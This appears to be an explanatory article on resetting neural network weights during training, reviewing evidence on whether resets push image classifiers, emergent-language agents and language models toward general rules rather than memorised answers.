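# Resetting weights during training to shape which strategies a model learns

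## What a weight reset does and how a model's strategy is tested

A weight reset overwrites some of the numbers a neural network has learned during training, usually with new random ones. Training then continues from the altered network. Researchers first used resets mainly to improve accuracy on new data and to keep networks able to learn as their data change. Some now use them to influence which of several possible solutions a network learns. A network can often fit its training data either by storing the answers or by learning a rule that produces them. It is an open question whether scheduled resets make a network more likely to learn the rule, and how much they harm everything else it has learned.

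### Weights, starting values, embeddings and fine-tuning

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. A weight is a number that gives the strength of a connection between neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adjusting these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. In an image model, the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. "Parameters" is a slightly broader term for all the learned numbers, including weights.

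Engineers set a network's weights to random values before training starts. The textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* explains that if all the neurons in a layer began with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same correction and stay identical, so a layer of 256 neurons could do no more than a single neuron. The size of the random numbers also matters. In the chapter's ten-layer example, a network whose starting weights were too small stayed at 10% accuracy, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes, while one with well-scaled weights reached about 86%. A "fresh initialisation" in a reset therefore normally means drawing new random weights at a scale that suits the network.

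A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and looks each one up in a table to get its embedding, a list of learned numbers. The embedding holds general information about the word, and later layers add information from the surrounding sentence. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on additional data, for instance to adapt it to a particular task.

### A reset as a function, and its four choices

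Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues, in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, give a definition that covers most of the methods in use. Write θ for the network's current parameters and θ_init for a fresh random draw of the same size. A reset is then any function R that combines the two:

θ_new = R(θ_init, θ)

A training run lasts N epochs (passes through the training data) and is divided into T equal stages, with the reset R applied between consecutive stages. With T = 1, there is no reset and training is ordinary.

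Anyone designing a reset has to settle which parameters it touches, what values they receive, how often it happens and when it stops.

The simplest answer to "which parameters" is all of them, though this throws away everything the network has learned unless something outside it carries the learning across. Some methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, do work this way: they blank the whole network and retrain it from a stored log of past experience. *AltNet* (2025) reports that such full resets cause sharp drops in performance. Most methods are partial, and Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write them with a mask:

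w_new = (1 − s) ⊙ w + s ⊙ η

Here w is the list of current weights, η is a list of fresh random ones, and s is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. The symbol ⊙ means "multiply entry by entry". Where s is 0 the old weight stays; where s is 1 the new one replaces it. Three weights (2.0, −1.0, 0.7) with the mask (0, 1, 0) and fresh values (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) become (2.0, 0.3, 0.7). (Some papers swap the meaning of 0 and 1, which changes nothing of substance.)

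Methods differ mostly in how they choose the mask s. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues list four earlier choices of what to reset: a new random subset each time (about 20% of the parameters in one version), the weights closest to zero, a fixed subset chosen before training, or only the last layers. Their own layerwise method starts at the input, keeping the lowest block of layers and redrawing everything above it, then later keeping the lowest two blocks, and so on. It also rescales the blocks it keeps and inserts a normalisation layer, so it does somewhat more than the mask formula describes. Other methods reset individual neurons that have gone inactive or contribute little. Masks can also be chosen by score in unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) ranks neurons by how critical they appear to be, redraws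 the top 30% of parameters at random, and retrains only those parameters on the data the model should keep.

As for the values, a fresh random draw is the usual choice. Another is the set of numbers the network started from, which an engineer has to have saved. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, reserve the word "rewind" for this and "reset" for a new draw, but many authors are looser, and both count as resets here. A third possibility is a blend of old and new. The best-known blend is shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, devised for networks that receive their data in instalments:

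new weight = λ × old weight + γ × fresh random weight

Zaidi and colleagues use λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 by default. If training has brought a weight to 2.0 and the fresh draw is 0.5, the new weight is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. Setting λ = 0 and γ = 1 gives a full reset, while λ = 1 and γ = 0 leaves the network unchanged.

A masked reset wipes some weights and spares the rest, whereas shrink-and-perturb alters every weight without wiping any. Ash and Adams prove that in a plain network (one with the common ReLU activation, no bias terms and no normalisation layers) multiplying every weight by λ leaves the top-ranked answer to every input unchanged. With L layers, this multiplies the scores from which the network picks its answer by λ to the power L, or 0.064 for λ = 0.4 and three layers, so the network gives the same answers with far less confidence. The shrinking therefore preserves stored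 answers as well as it preserves general rules, and if shrink-and-perturb favours one over the other, the effect must come from the random part or from the retraining that follows.

Zaidi and colleagues train for 200 epochs on their smaller image datasets and try splitting training into between 2 and 25 stages, with a reset between stages. Five stages of 40 epochs, for example, mean four resets. The intervals need not be equal. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks' ability to learn fell most severely very early in training, and that the drop after each later reset became milder. The paper suggests that this pattern would favour frequent resets at the start and rarer ones afterwards.

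Resets also have to end before training does, because accuracy falls abruptly after each one and the network needs time to recover. In the staged scheme, the last stage always runs without resets, but a designer may want to stop resetting much earlier. Temporary forgetting, a method for language models, reinitializes the word embeddings at intervals during the first part of training and then stops, which gives the model time to store useful facts about common words.

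### Procedures that resemble resets

Three other common techniques also disturb a network in training, and it is easy to take them for resets.

Dropout switches neurons off at random. In the version that *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced, each hidden neuron has a 50% chance of being off for any given training example. A neuron keeps its learned weights while it is off, and all neurons are on at test time.

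Pruning sets some weights, usually the smallest, to zero and keeps them there, usually to make a network that is smaller and needs less compute. After a reset, by contrast, the altered weights resume training. Iterative magnitude pruning, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, combines pruning with resets. Each round zeroes and freezes the small weights, then rewinds the others to their starting values before training again.

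The learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training moves the weights. Engineers commonly let it decline over a run, and a restart raises it again without changing the weights themselves. Since many reset schedules restart the learning rate at the same moment, the restart might cause a gain that seems to come from the reset. Zaidi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using data augmentation and a declining learning rate but no weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero). At least in that setting, the restart did not explain the gain. Ordinary training reached 71.2% accuracy, restarts alone reached 71.0%, and shrink-and-perturb reached 75.4%.

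### Stored answers and general rules

A memorised shortcut stores the answers to training inputs, or surface cues that happen to go with those answers, and fails on new inputs. A general algorithm computes the answer using a rule that also works for inputs that were not in the training data.

Adding two numbers below 100 shows the difference. One way is to store the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs in a table. The other is the school method of adding the units, carrying the one if there is one, and adding the tens. The school method requires the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

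Accuracy on the training data cannot distinguish the two solutions, since both can score 100%. The standard test uses examples held back from training, and it is often enough. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built a toy task in which only 3 of 128 input numbers determined the label and the other 125 were noise. After 1,800 training steps on 256 examples, their network labelled all of its training data correctly but only about 51% of new examples, where guessing among the eight labels would give 12.5%. The held-back examples showed that the network had learned some of the rule and relied on noise for the rest.

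The remedy fails when the test resembles the training data too closely. If training has covered every pair of numbers below 100, the table will answer every question in that range correctly. Real benchmarks can have the same problem when models train on the questions later used to test them, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. The problem is subtler in language, where a test sentence may be new but contain only familiar words, so stored facts about those words are enough to answer correctly.

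A network's strategy is harder to test when it holds both solutions at once. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 gives 13. They trained on half of all possible pairs and replaced the answers to 35% of those with random labels. A network without regularisation (measures against overfitting) learned nearly all of its training answers, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all the held-back sums correctly. A network with suitable weight decay also did almost perfectly on the held-back sums, but gave the true answers on the corrupted training pairs. The two networks look alike on test accuracy, even though only the first has stored the false sums, of which there are several hundred or more, depending on the size of the clock.

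### Two kinds of test

Those networks were told apart using inputs on which the two strategies give different answers. The same test works for ordinary sums if the training data contain a planted error, such as 27 + 38 = 75. Given 27 + 38, a network that looks up answers in a memorized table returns 75, while one that carries returns 65. The other kind of test uses inputs that the table could not contain, such as three-digit numbers for a network trained only on two-digit numbers.

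| Question | Answer from a table | Answer by carrying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 + 34, seen in training | 46 | 46 |
| 27 + 38, taught wrongly as 75 | 75 | 65 |
| 127 + 438, never seen | no entry | 565 |

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested language models on inputs where the two strategies conflict and on unseen inputs. To create a conflict, they swapped nouns and adjectives, as in "The happy is dog". A model that relies on what it has stored about "dog" (an in-weights strategy) will class it as a noun, while one that relies on its position in the sentence (an in-context strategy) will class it as an adjective. To create unseen inputs, they replaced a word's embedding with random numbers.

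A study of resets needs both tests because they measure different things. A conflict test shows which strategy prevails on familiar inputs, but it cannot show that the losing strategy is absent. The unregularised network of Doshi and colleagues, for example, gave the planted wrong answers but could still add. A test on unseen inputs shows whether the network contains a working rule, but a pass doesn't show whether the network uses that rule when it has a stored answer. A failure is also ambiguous, because a network might carry correctly across two columns and fail on a third only because training never updated the weights that read it.

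Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that networks trained on small arithmetic-like tasks can fit their training data and then, long afterwards and without any reset, jump from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples. A test result therefore describes a network only at the moment it was tested. To show that a reset caused a network to learn a rule, an experimenter has to compare the reset network with one that trained for just as long without a reset.

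Researchers disagree about what resets accomplish. Zhou and colleagues hold that a suitable reset damages memorised material more than general features, so repeated forgetting and relearning favour the general features. Another view, which grew out of Ash and Adams's work and now guides methods such as *FIRE* (2026), is that resets mainly restore plasticity, a network's capacity to keep learning from new data. Zaidi and colleagues give reason to think that resets add little or nothing to accuracy on correctly labelled data once engineers have tuned the rest of the training well.

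## The view that resets favour general rules over memorised ones

The evidence for selection comes mostly from experiments between 2019 and 2022 with small image classifiers and with pairs of networks that invent simple languages. Zhou and colleagues brought this work together in 2022 by observing that several training methods, which other groups had devised separately and explained differently, all damage a trained network and then train it again. They called this pattern forget-and-relearn and proposed that the methods all succeed because the damage affects memorised material more than general rules.

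### The forget-and-relearn hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues count a step as forgetting if it makes a network worse on its training data without wiping out everything it has learned from them. Let N be a trained network, f(N) the network after the step, D the training data, and C the average accuracy of a randomly initialised network on D. Then f is a forgetting operation if it meets two conditions:

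1. Whenever N scores above C on the training data, f(N) scores lower than N with probability 1.
2. The mutual information between f(N) and D is positive, which means that the altered network still carries some trace of the training data.

In practice it is enough to check that a reset lowers training accuracy but leaves it above chance. A ten-class network that drops from 100% to 60% meets both conditions. Shrinking every weight by the same factor fails the first, because in a plain network this changes no answers and accuracy stays at 100%. Redrawing every weight fails the second, because the network retains nothing it learned from the training data.

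The hypothesis is that repeatedly resetting and retraining a network strengthens the features that survive each reset and prove useful again. If resets tend to spare desirable features, repeating them should steer the network toward those features.

Suppose a network distinguishes roses from daisies partly by detecting petal shape and partly by having memorised individual photographs. According to the hypothesis, resetting some weights damages the memorised photographs more than the petal detector, because they depend on a more brittle and specialised arrangement of weights. Retraining then starts with a rough petal detector and some new random weights. Training strengthens the petal detector because it is useful whatever the new weights are, whereas the remains of a memorised photograph were useful only in combination with the weights that were reset. Each round of resetting and retraining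 shifts the network slightly further towards using petal shape.

This argument could fail if a reset damages general rules and memorised examples equally, if retraining makes the network memorise the photographs again, or if the gains stop after one round. Zhou and colleagues expect the finished network to relearn its hard examples using simpler features rather than ignore them. They note that memorising rare cases often improves accuracy on new data.

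### Testing what a reset damages

Zhou and colleagues tested what a reset destroys by training a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gave 10% of the examples random labels, which a network can only memorise. At every training step they copied the network, damaged the copy, and compared its accuracy on the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. They damaged the copy either by redrawing a random subset of its weights or by setting the small weights to zero and rewinding the rest to their starting values. Both methods reduced accuracy more on the mislabelled examples, even at points where the undamaged network got every example right.

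They found the same pattern when comparing easy and hard examples, and it held in larger networks. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they tested only images that the network already classified correctly. Redrawing 20% of the weights at random cut accuracy to 45.6% on the easy images and 17.9% on the hard ones. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, depended on how far back the weights were rewound. Zeroing the small weights and rewinding the others to the start of training brought accuracy close to chance and left only a small gap between the groups. Rewinding to the third epoch instead preserved much more accuracy and widened the gap.

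The mislabelled digits are better evidence than the hard examples. Zhou and colleagues defined a hard example as one with a small gap between the network's top two scores, so almost any disturbance would change those answers first, however the network had learned them. Mislabelled examples are not chosen for having a small gap, though memorised answers may also tend to have one. The experiment therefore shows that memorised answers are more fragile under random damage. It does not show whether they occupy particular weights, which researchers have studied more directly.

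### Resetting the later layers

If memorised material is concentrated in one part of a network, resetting that part should work better than resetting weights at random. Zhou and colleagues chose which layers to reset using work by Baldock and colleagues on "prediction depth". At each layer, an image's label can be predicted by finding the training images with the most similar activity and taking their most common label. The image's prediction depth is the layer after which this prediction agrees with the network's final answer, and it tends to be later for hard images. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the early layers, reset all the layers above a chosen point to new random values, retrained for 200 epochs, and repeated the cycle, a method they call later-layer forgetting.

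They compared it with knowledge evolution, an earlier method by Taha and colleagues that resets part of every layer. Knowledge evolution splits the weights once, before training, either at random or by their position in the network, and then gives the same part new random values in every round. The main comparison used the split by position. All the networks had 18 layers and trained on small image collections, such as the Flower dataset, which has ten training images for each of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives accuracy on test images after ten extra rounds of training, with the same total number of epochs for each method.

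| Dataset | Ordinary training | Knowledge evolution | Later-layer resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flower | 66.89% | 63.25% | 70.87% |
| Birds | 70.50% | 66.51% | 72.47% |
| Aircraft | 65.29% | 63.32% | 70.82% |
| Indoor scenes | 61.29% | 59.58% | 64.40% |
| Dogs | 66.19% | 63.86% | 68.51% |

A single round of training reached only 51.02% on Flower, about 20 points below later-layer resets. The equally long baseline shows that about 16 of those points came from longer training alone, and the resets added the other four.

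Knowledge evolution did worse than ordinary training of the same length, contrary to what Taha and colleagues claimed. Zhou and colleagues explain this with their first condition. After the first round or two, training accuracy stayed near 100% even immediately after a reset, so the network was forgetting nothing. That fits the hypothesis well, but when they repeated the comparison with a different regulariser, knowledge evolution beat longer ordinary training on three of the five datasets. This is consistent with their explanation only if the resets did cause forgetting in those runs.

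As a check, Zhou and colleagues reversed the method and reset the early layers. On the Flower dataset, this did worse than both later-layer resets and ordinary long training, even though it re-randomised only 6% or 25% of the weights, compared with 75% for later-layer resets. So where a reset happens matters more than how many weights it changes. The result is weaker evidence that the later layers hold the memorised material, because they all depend on the early layers, and damage there would spoil general and memorised answers alike.

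### The freezing experiments

Repeatedly resetting the later layers could help in two ways. It could improve the later layers themselves, which in ordinary training begin learning while the early layers are still changing and may overfit to half-formed features. After a reset, they would learn from better-developed features. Resetting could also improve the early layers by making them work with many different sets of later layers.

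Zhou and colleagues separated these possibilities on the Flower dataset by freezing parts of the network, so that training could not change them. When they froze the early layers after the first round and kept resetting and retraining the later ones, accuracy did not improve significantly. In a second experiment, they gave the later layers new random weights each round and froze them, training only the early layers and the output layer. Accuracy still rose significantly.

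A final variant froze the later layers at the same random values in every round and did much worse than drawing new values each time. The gain therefore lies in the early layers and depends on re-initialising the later layers differently each round.

These experiments are the best evidence for selection because they test the mechanism as well as the outcome. A feature that works with only one particular set of later weights stops being useful at the next reset, so training favours features that work with many sets. However, the experiments cover one dataset with three runs per condition, and they measure accuracy on new photographs from the same collection. None of the image experiments used a conflict test, in which a stored answer and a general rule give different results.

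### The layerwise method and its explanations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2021. Their layerwise method keeps more of the network with each round and re-randomises everything above, so the early layers get the most training. They compared it with four other kinds of reset and with ordinary training in more than 2,000 experiments on four types of network and 12 image datasets. Layerwise resets usually did best. On one collection of bird photographs, for example, they raised the accuracy of a compact network called MobileNet from 6.6% to 9.8%. Both figures are low, but the networks learned from few images, and the researchers deliberately used the same settings for every dataset.

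Their toy task, in which most of the input was noise, tests more directly whether resets favour general rules. Layerwise resets raised accuracy on new examples from about 51% to 72.3%, with the same data and number of training steps. Resetting a new random subset of the weights each time did just as well, at 72.9%. At least in this small network, resets didn't need to target particular layers to help it find the signal.

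Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the improvement:

- **Margin.** The margin is the gap between the score for the correct label and the next-highest score. Known mathematical limits on a network's error become tighter as the margin grows, provided the weights do not grow too. Layerwise resets widened the margin on the training images while leaving the size of the weights about the same. The informal explanation is that, in the last round, the network fits all its training images within a few epochs and spends the remaining time widening the gaps.
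- **Flat minima.** Training ends at a low point of the error, and that low point can be a narrow pit or a broad valley. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added random noise to all the weights, the networks trained with layerwise resets lost less accuracy than the ordinary ones. This suggests a broader valley, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data.
- **General rules.** Early layers tend to learn features that serve many purposes, while later ones specialise and separate examples whose labels are random. Concentrating training on the early layers should therefore encourage rules and discourage memorisation.

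The experiments measured the margin and the flatness, but neither measurement can be used to distinguish a general rule from a sturdier way of storing answers. The explanation in terms of general rules rests mainly on other researchers' earlier findings about early and late layers.

Some of the benefit may come from the rescaling and normalisation that accompany the layerwise resets. In a harder version of the toy task with weight decay, rescaling alone reached 89% at one setting, compared with 85% for the full method and 54% for ordinary training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say that rescaling without resets usually brings only a modest gain on real images. Zhou and colleagues got better results from the layerwise schedule after removing the rescaling and normalisation. The schedule then came close to later-layer resets on Flower (68.43% against 69.48%), and was slightly ahead when they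 used their other regulariser (73.72% against 73.48%).

### Where the image results stop

Both groups found that the benefit depends on having little data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues saw no benefit on large datasets. Zhou and colleagues tried later-layer resets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two strong networks and published training settings, and found no improvement over longer ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, one network scored 80.95% with resets and 81.29% without. This agrees with Zaidi and colleagues' finding that resets add little to well-tuned training. Resets did help on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Training with resets reached 56.92% there, compared with 54.37% after one ordinary round and 49.27% after long ordinary training.

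Sarfi, Karimpour and colleagues (2023) posed a more serious challenge in *Simulated Annealing in Early Layers Leads to Better Generalization*, which tested whether the features were useful on other kinds of image. They trained 50-layer networks on Tiny-ImageNet, then replaced the output layer and trained only the new one on each of five other datasets. If resets favour general features, the reset network should have done well. On Flower, it scored 22.84%, while an ordinary network scored 34.31% after one round of training and another scored 26.96% after as many epochs as the reset network. The reset network also scored below both ordinary networks on the other four datasets.

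Sarfi and colleagues think constantly resetting the later layers pushes task-specific information into the early ones. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same shift, with more images classified at an earlier layer, but took it as a sign that the network was using simpler, more general features. The transfer results support Sarfi and colleagues' explanation, at least for this network and dataset.

Sarfi and colleagues' own method starts each round by training the early layers to increase the error for a while, then trains them normally, without resetting any weights. It reached 59.22% on Tiny-ImageNet and 45.68% when transferred to Flower. The method is still a form of forgetting and relearning, so its success counts against later-layer resets more than against the broader hypothesis. Their Tiny-ImageNet scores for ordinary training and later-layer resets match Zhou and colleagues' to the second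 decimal place, so they are not an independent replication. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the image results in 2025 or 2026.

Resets can also improve transfer. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) repeatedly re-randomised only the weights leading into the output classes during training. They then tested the networks on 600 new classes of handwritten characters, presented one image at a time. Networks trained with these resets reached a final accuracy of 67%, compared with about 42% for otherwise similar networks trained without them. Frati and colleagues suggest that the features had become good at adapting to a new output layer because each reset had required the same adaptation during training. The result suggests that repeated resets produce features suited to whatever conditions the resets create, which is a narrower benefit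 than a preference for general rules.

### A game in which networks invent a language

The language experiments show the difference between a rule and a list more clearly. They use a signalling game described by the philosopher David Lewis. One network, the speaker, receives an object and sends a short message. Another, the listener, receives the message and has to pick out the object from several candidates. Both get a reward if the choice is right, and the symbols have no preset meanings.

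Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, used 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. A message had two symbols from an alphabet of eight. The networks could succeed with either a compositional language, in which one symbol gives the colour and the other gives the shape, or a code book that assigns an arbitrary message to each object. Only the compositional language allows a speaker that has learned "blue" and "star" to describe a blue star it has never seen.

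Researchers use topographic similarity to measure where a language lies between these extremes. It is the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are. A perfectly compositional language scores 1. The random code books that Li and Bowling built averaged 0.13.

In their main experiment, Li and Bowling replaced the listener with a randomly initialised one every 6,000 training steps, for a total of 50 listeners, while the speaker continued learning. Averaged over 1,000 runs, topographic similarity rose to 0.59, whereas it drifted down to 0.51 with a single listener throughout. Communication succeeded about 97% of the time in both conditions. The effect is reliable but modest, and most of the languages remained far from fully compositional.

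*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger effect from replacing both networks. The method adapts iterated learning, a model of how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. In every generation, a new speaker trains briefly on messages from the previous speaker, and a new listener learns from the new speaker. The two then train together by playing the game, after which the speaker produces messages for the next generation.

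Ren and colleagues held some of the 64 possible objects out of training to test whether the languages extended to new combinations. The table shows how often the listener chose correctly on the held-out objects.

| Which networks they reset | 8 objects held out | 32 objects held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 59.8% | 21.0% |
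| Both | 84.7% | 55.8% |

All the pairs scored at least 94% on the objects they had trained on. This is probably the most convincing result for the selection view, because the test uses inputs that a code book could not cover and the comparison includes networks that were never reset. However, the result comes from a tiny artificial world, and unlike resetting part of one large model, the method replaces whole networks and passes the language on through stored messages.

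### Why resets make the languages more regular

Li and Bowling attributed their result to ease of teaching. They showed that a new listener learns a compositional language faster than it learns a code book, so a speaker that must keep teaching new listeners earns more reward if its language is compositional.

A follow-up by Li and Bowling complicated this view. When they replaced ten listeners one at a time, the speaker always had a beginner to teach, yet topographic similarity stayed around 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. They concluded that the change had to be abrupt. When a sole listener is replaced, success falls to 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five candidates. The speaker's messages then become more varied, and it can abandon old conventions. Replacing one listener in ten lowers success only to about 82%, so the speaker has little reason to change.

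Zhou and colleagues reject the teaching explanation. They see a listener reset as one-sided forgetting, because the speaker controls the messages but keeps all its weights, so they periodically redrew 90% of the weights in both networks. This "partial balanced forgetting" produced clearly more compositional languages than resetting the listener alone. They also trained a speaker on a language that was half compositional and half code book, and found that random damage hurt the code-book half more.

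That experiment supports their account, but it does not rule out ease of teaching as an explanation. A listener that has lost 90% of its weights is close to a beginner, and the speaker still has to communicate with it. The results from Ren and colleagues are stronger evidence against teaching as the main cause, because resetting only the speaker greatly improved performance on unseen objects, while resetting only the listener had almost no effect.

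Researchers also disagree about which phase of iterated learning makes the language more regular. Ren and colleagues credit the brief study period. Regular patterns are quicker to learn, so a new speaker that stops studying early will have picked up the regular part of the old language and missed many of the exceptions. Zhou and colleagues tracked topographic similarity through both phases and found that it generally overtook the previous generation's level only once the networks were playing the game. They therefore treat the short study period as the forgetting step and the game as the relearning that strengthens what survived. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the rise during the game may still depend on the selective copying that came before it.

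A third explanation makes resets look more like ordinary protection against overfitting. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the error in such games splits into two parts:

total error = H(X | M) + average of D(ideal listener ‖ actual listener)

H(X | M) is the uncertainty left about the object X once the message M is known, so it is zero if every message identifies a single object. The other term measures how far the actual listener's guesses are from those of the best possible listener for that speaker. Rita and colleagues found that this second term overfits, meaning that the two networks learn to communicate about the training objects in a way that fails on new ones.

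To control this, they reset the listener's weights after every update to the speaker, then trained it only until its performance on held-out objects stopped improving. The languages became more compositional and worked better for new objects. On this account, the main factor is how closely the listener fits the training objects, and a reset is one of several ways to limit that.

### What repetition strengthens

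A more compositional language does not always generalise better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity, a measure of compositionality, and success on held-out objects. But *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports no correlation between compositionality and generalisation, although new learners learned compositional languages more easily. Kharitonov (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that even this advantage in learning speed depends on the task. Scores on held-out objects are therefore better evidence of generalisation than topographic similarity alone.

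In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained networks to describe how bouncy and how slippery a ball was after watching it on video. The speaker communicated with three listeners, all of which were reset every 40 epochs. Fifty-four per cent of these runs produced a compositional code, compared with 20% of runs without resets. The runs without resets also lacked the group of listeners, so the resets may not explain the whole difference. The 80 runs with resets averaged 77.7% on unseen combinations of properties (79.3% for the compositional runs and 75.9% for the others), the same average as the runs without resets. Resets were therefore associated with more regular codes but not with better average performance on new cases. When the task was to identify the category of a photograph, the networks memorised a code for each class and did little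 better than guessing on new classes.

The amount of forgetting matters too. Zhou and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks zone" in which a network forgets enough to avoid returning to the same solution, but not so much that it cannot build on earlier rounds. Ren and colleagues had measured a similar effect by varying how long each new speaker studied the old messages. After 100 rounds of study, topographic similarity in the last generations was only 0.20, because almost nothing had passed from one speaker to the next. It peaked at about 0.94 with 1,500 to 2,000 rounds and fell back to 0.84 with 8,000, when the new speaker copied the exceptions as well. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), which studies forgetting across many kinds of learning, also found that an intermediate amount can make learning most efficient, but this does not show that the right amount of forgetting produces rules.

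The larger uncertainty is what repeated relearning strengthens. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) draws on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of ideal statistical learners, each learning from the previous one's output, converges to whatever the learners expected before they saw any data. Neural networks are not ideal statistical learners, and resets within a single training run keep showing the network the original data. Even so, the result suggests that repetition strengthens whatever a learner already finds easy. In the signalling game, that happens to be the compositional language. In a photograph collection, it could be a surface cue, such as a background colour that usually goes with a certain animal. Such a cue is easy to learn and useful in every round, so forget-and-relearn gives no reason to expect that resets would remove it. Zhou and colleagues did not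 test this, because they used memorised examples as their measure of undesirable information.

Frequency can protect exceptions in a similar way. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) ran iterated learning with some meanings much more common than others. The rarer meanings came to follow a shared grammar, but very common ones could keep irregular forms, like "went" in English, because each new learner met them often enough to learn them individually. An answer that a network has memorised from very common training data could survive repeated resets for the same reason.

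## Resetting word embeddings to make a language model use context

The image experiments measured whether resets improved accuracy, but not whether the networks had stopped relying on stored answers. Anand and colleagues tested for this reliance in language models, using tasks that a network can solve either by storing a fact about each word or by using the context in the sentence. They reset only the word embeddings, the most likely place for such facts, and checked which strategy the network used. They took the reset from a method for adapting language models to new languages.

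### Active forgetting and new languages

One way to adapt an English language model to another language without much compute is to keep its main layers, which researchers call the body, and train new word embeddings on text in the new language. This assumes that embeddings hold the meanings of single words while the body does more general reasoning that languages share. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, found that this works badly when text in the new language is scarce. With plenty of text, a standard model scored nearly 80% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With fewer than 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), its accuracy dropped steeply, eventually to about 35%, which is close to guessing.

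Chen and colleagues suspected that the body depended on one particular set of embeddings. Their remedy, active forgetting, replaces the whole embedding table with new random numbers every 1,000 updates during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, while the body keeps its weights. They trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, this way for 125,000 updates, so its body had to work with about 125 different embedding tables. The error jumped after each reset and then fell again.

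They then gave the models only 5 million tokens of each new language. The table shows averages across languages.

| Test | Standard model | Active forgetting | Average relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.3 | 62.7 | 21.2% |
| MLQA (answering questions about a text) | 34.3 | 43.4 | 33.8% |
| XQuAD (answering questions about a text) | 36.1 | 49.0 | 60.9% |

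The relative gains look larger than the differences in score because they are averages of each language's percentage improvement, and some languages started with very low scores. Turkish, for example, rose from 13.0 to 41.4 on XQuAD, a gain of 219%. Languages unlike English generally benefited most, though Vietnamese got slightly worse on XNLI. English accuracy on XNLI fell only a little, from 86.1% to 85.1%.

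Chen and colleagues propose that standard models store "shortcut" knowledge that works only with certain embeddings, and that resets force the body to learn more general reasoning. Their experiments do not test this. The body may simply have become good at working with new embeddings through practice, just as the networks of Frati and colleagues became good at adapting to new output layers.

### "The gluck is wug"

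Someone who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" is an adjective without having seen either word before. Anand and colleagues call the equivalent ability in a language model structural in-context learning. A model has it if it can still do a task when random numbers replace a word's embedding. The researchers contrast it with conditional in-context learning, which also uses the surrounding text but may work only when the model knows the words.

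They looked for this ability in the MultiBERTs, a public set of models that repeat the training of the language model BERT from different random starting weights. The set includes copies saved at several points during training. At each point, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's class from the model's internal activity. They then applied the probe to sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of the noun and the adjective. The probe's accuracy on these sentences rose early in the models' training and then fell to chance.

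The models also gradually relied less on context for familiar words. In conflict sentences such as "The happy is dog", the probe's answers increasingly matched each word's usual class rather than the class its position implied. Context also added less and less to what the probe could extract from the embedding alone. This happened sooner for frequent words than for rare ones, probably because frequent words get many more training updates.

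Probe results are indirect evidence, though. Anand and colleagues trained the probe on real words, so late in training it may have learned to detect the stored class, which a random embedding lacks. In that case, the model could still have inferred the class from context in a form that the probe missed.

Their test of Pythia-1.4B, a text-generating model with 1.4 billion parameters, avoids this problem because it uses the model's own predictions. The model had to complete the syllogism "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are", and was correct if it gave Z a higher probability than Y. When all three terms were letters of the alphabet, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose early and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A score below chance means that the model systematically preferred Y, perhaps because Y had followed "all X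 are" earlier in the text.

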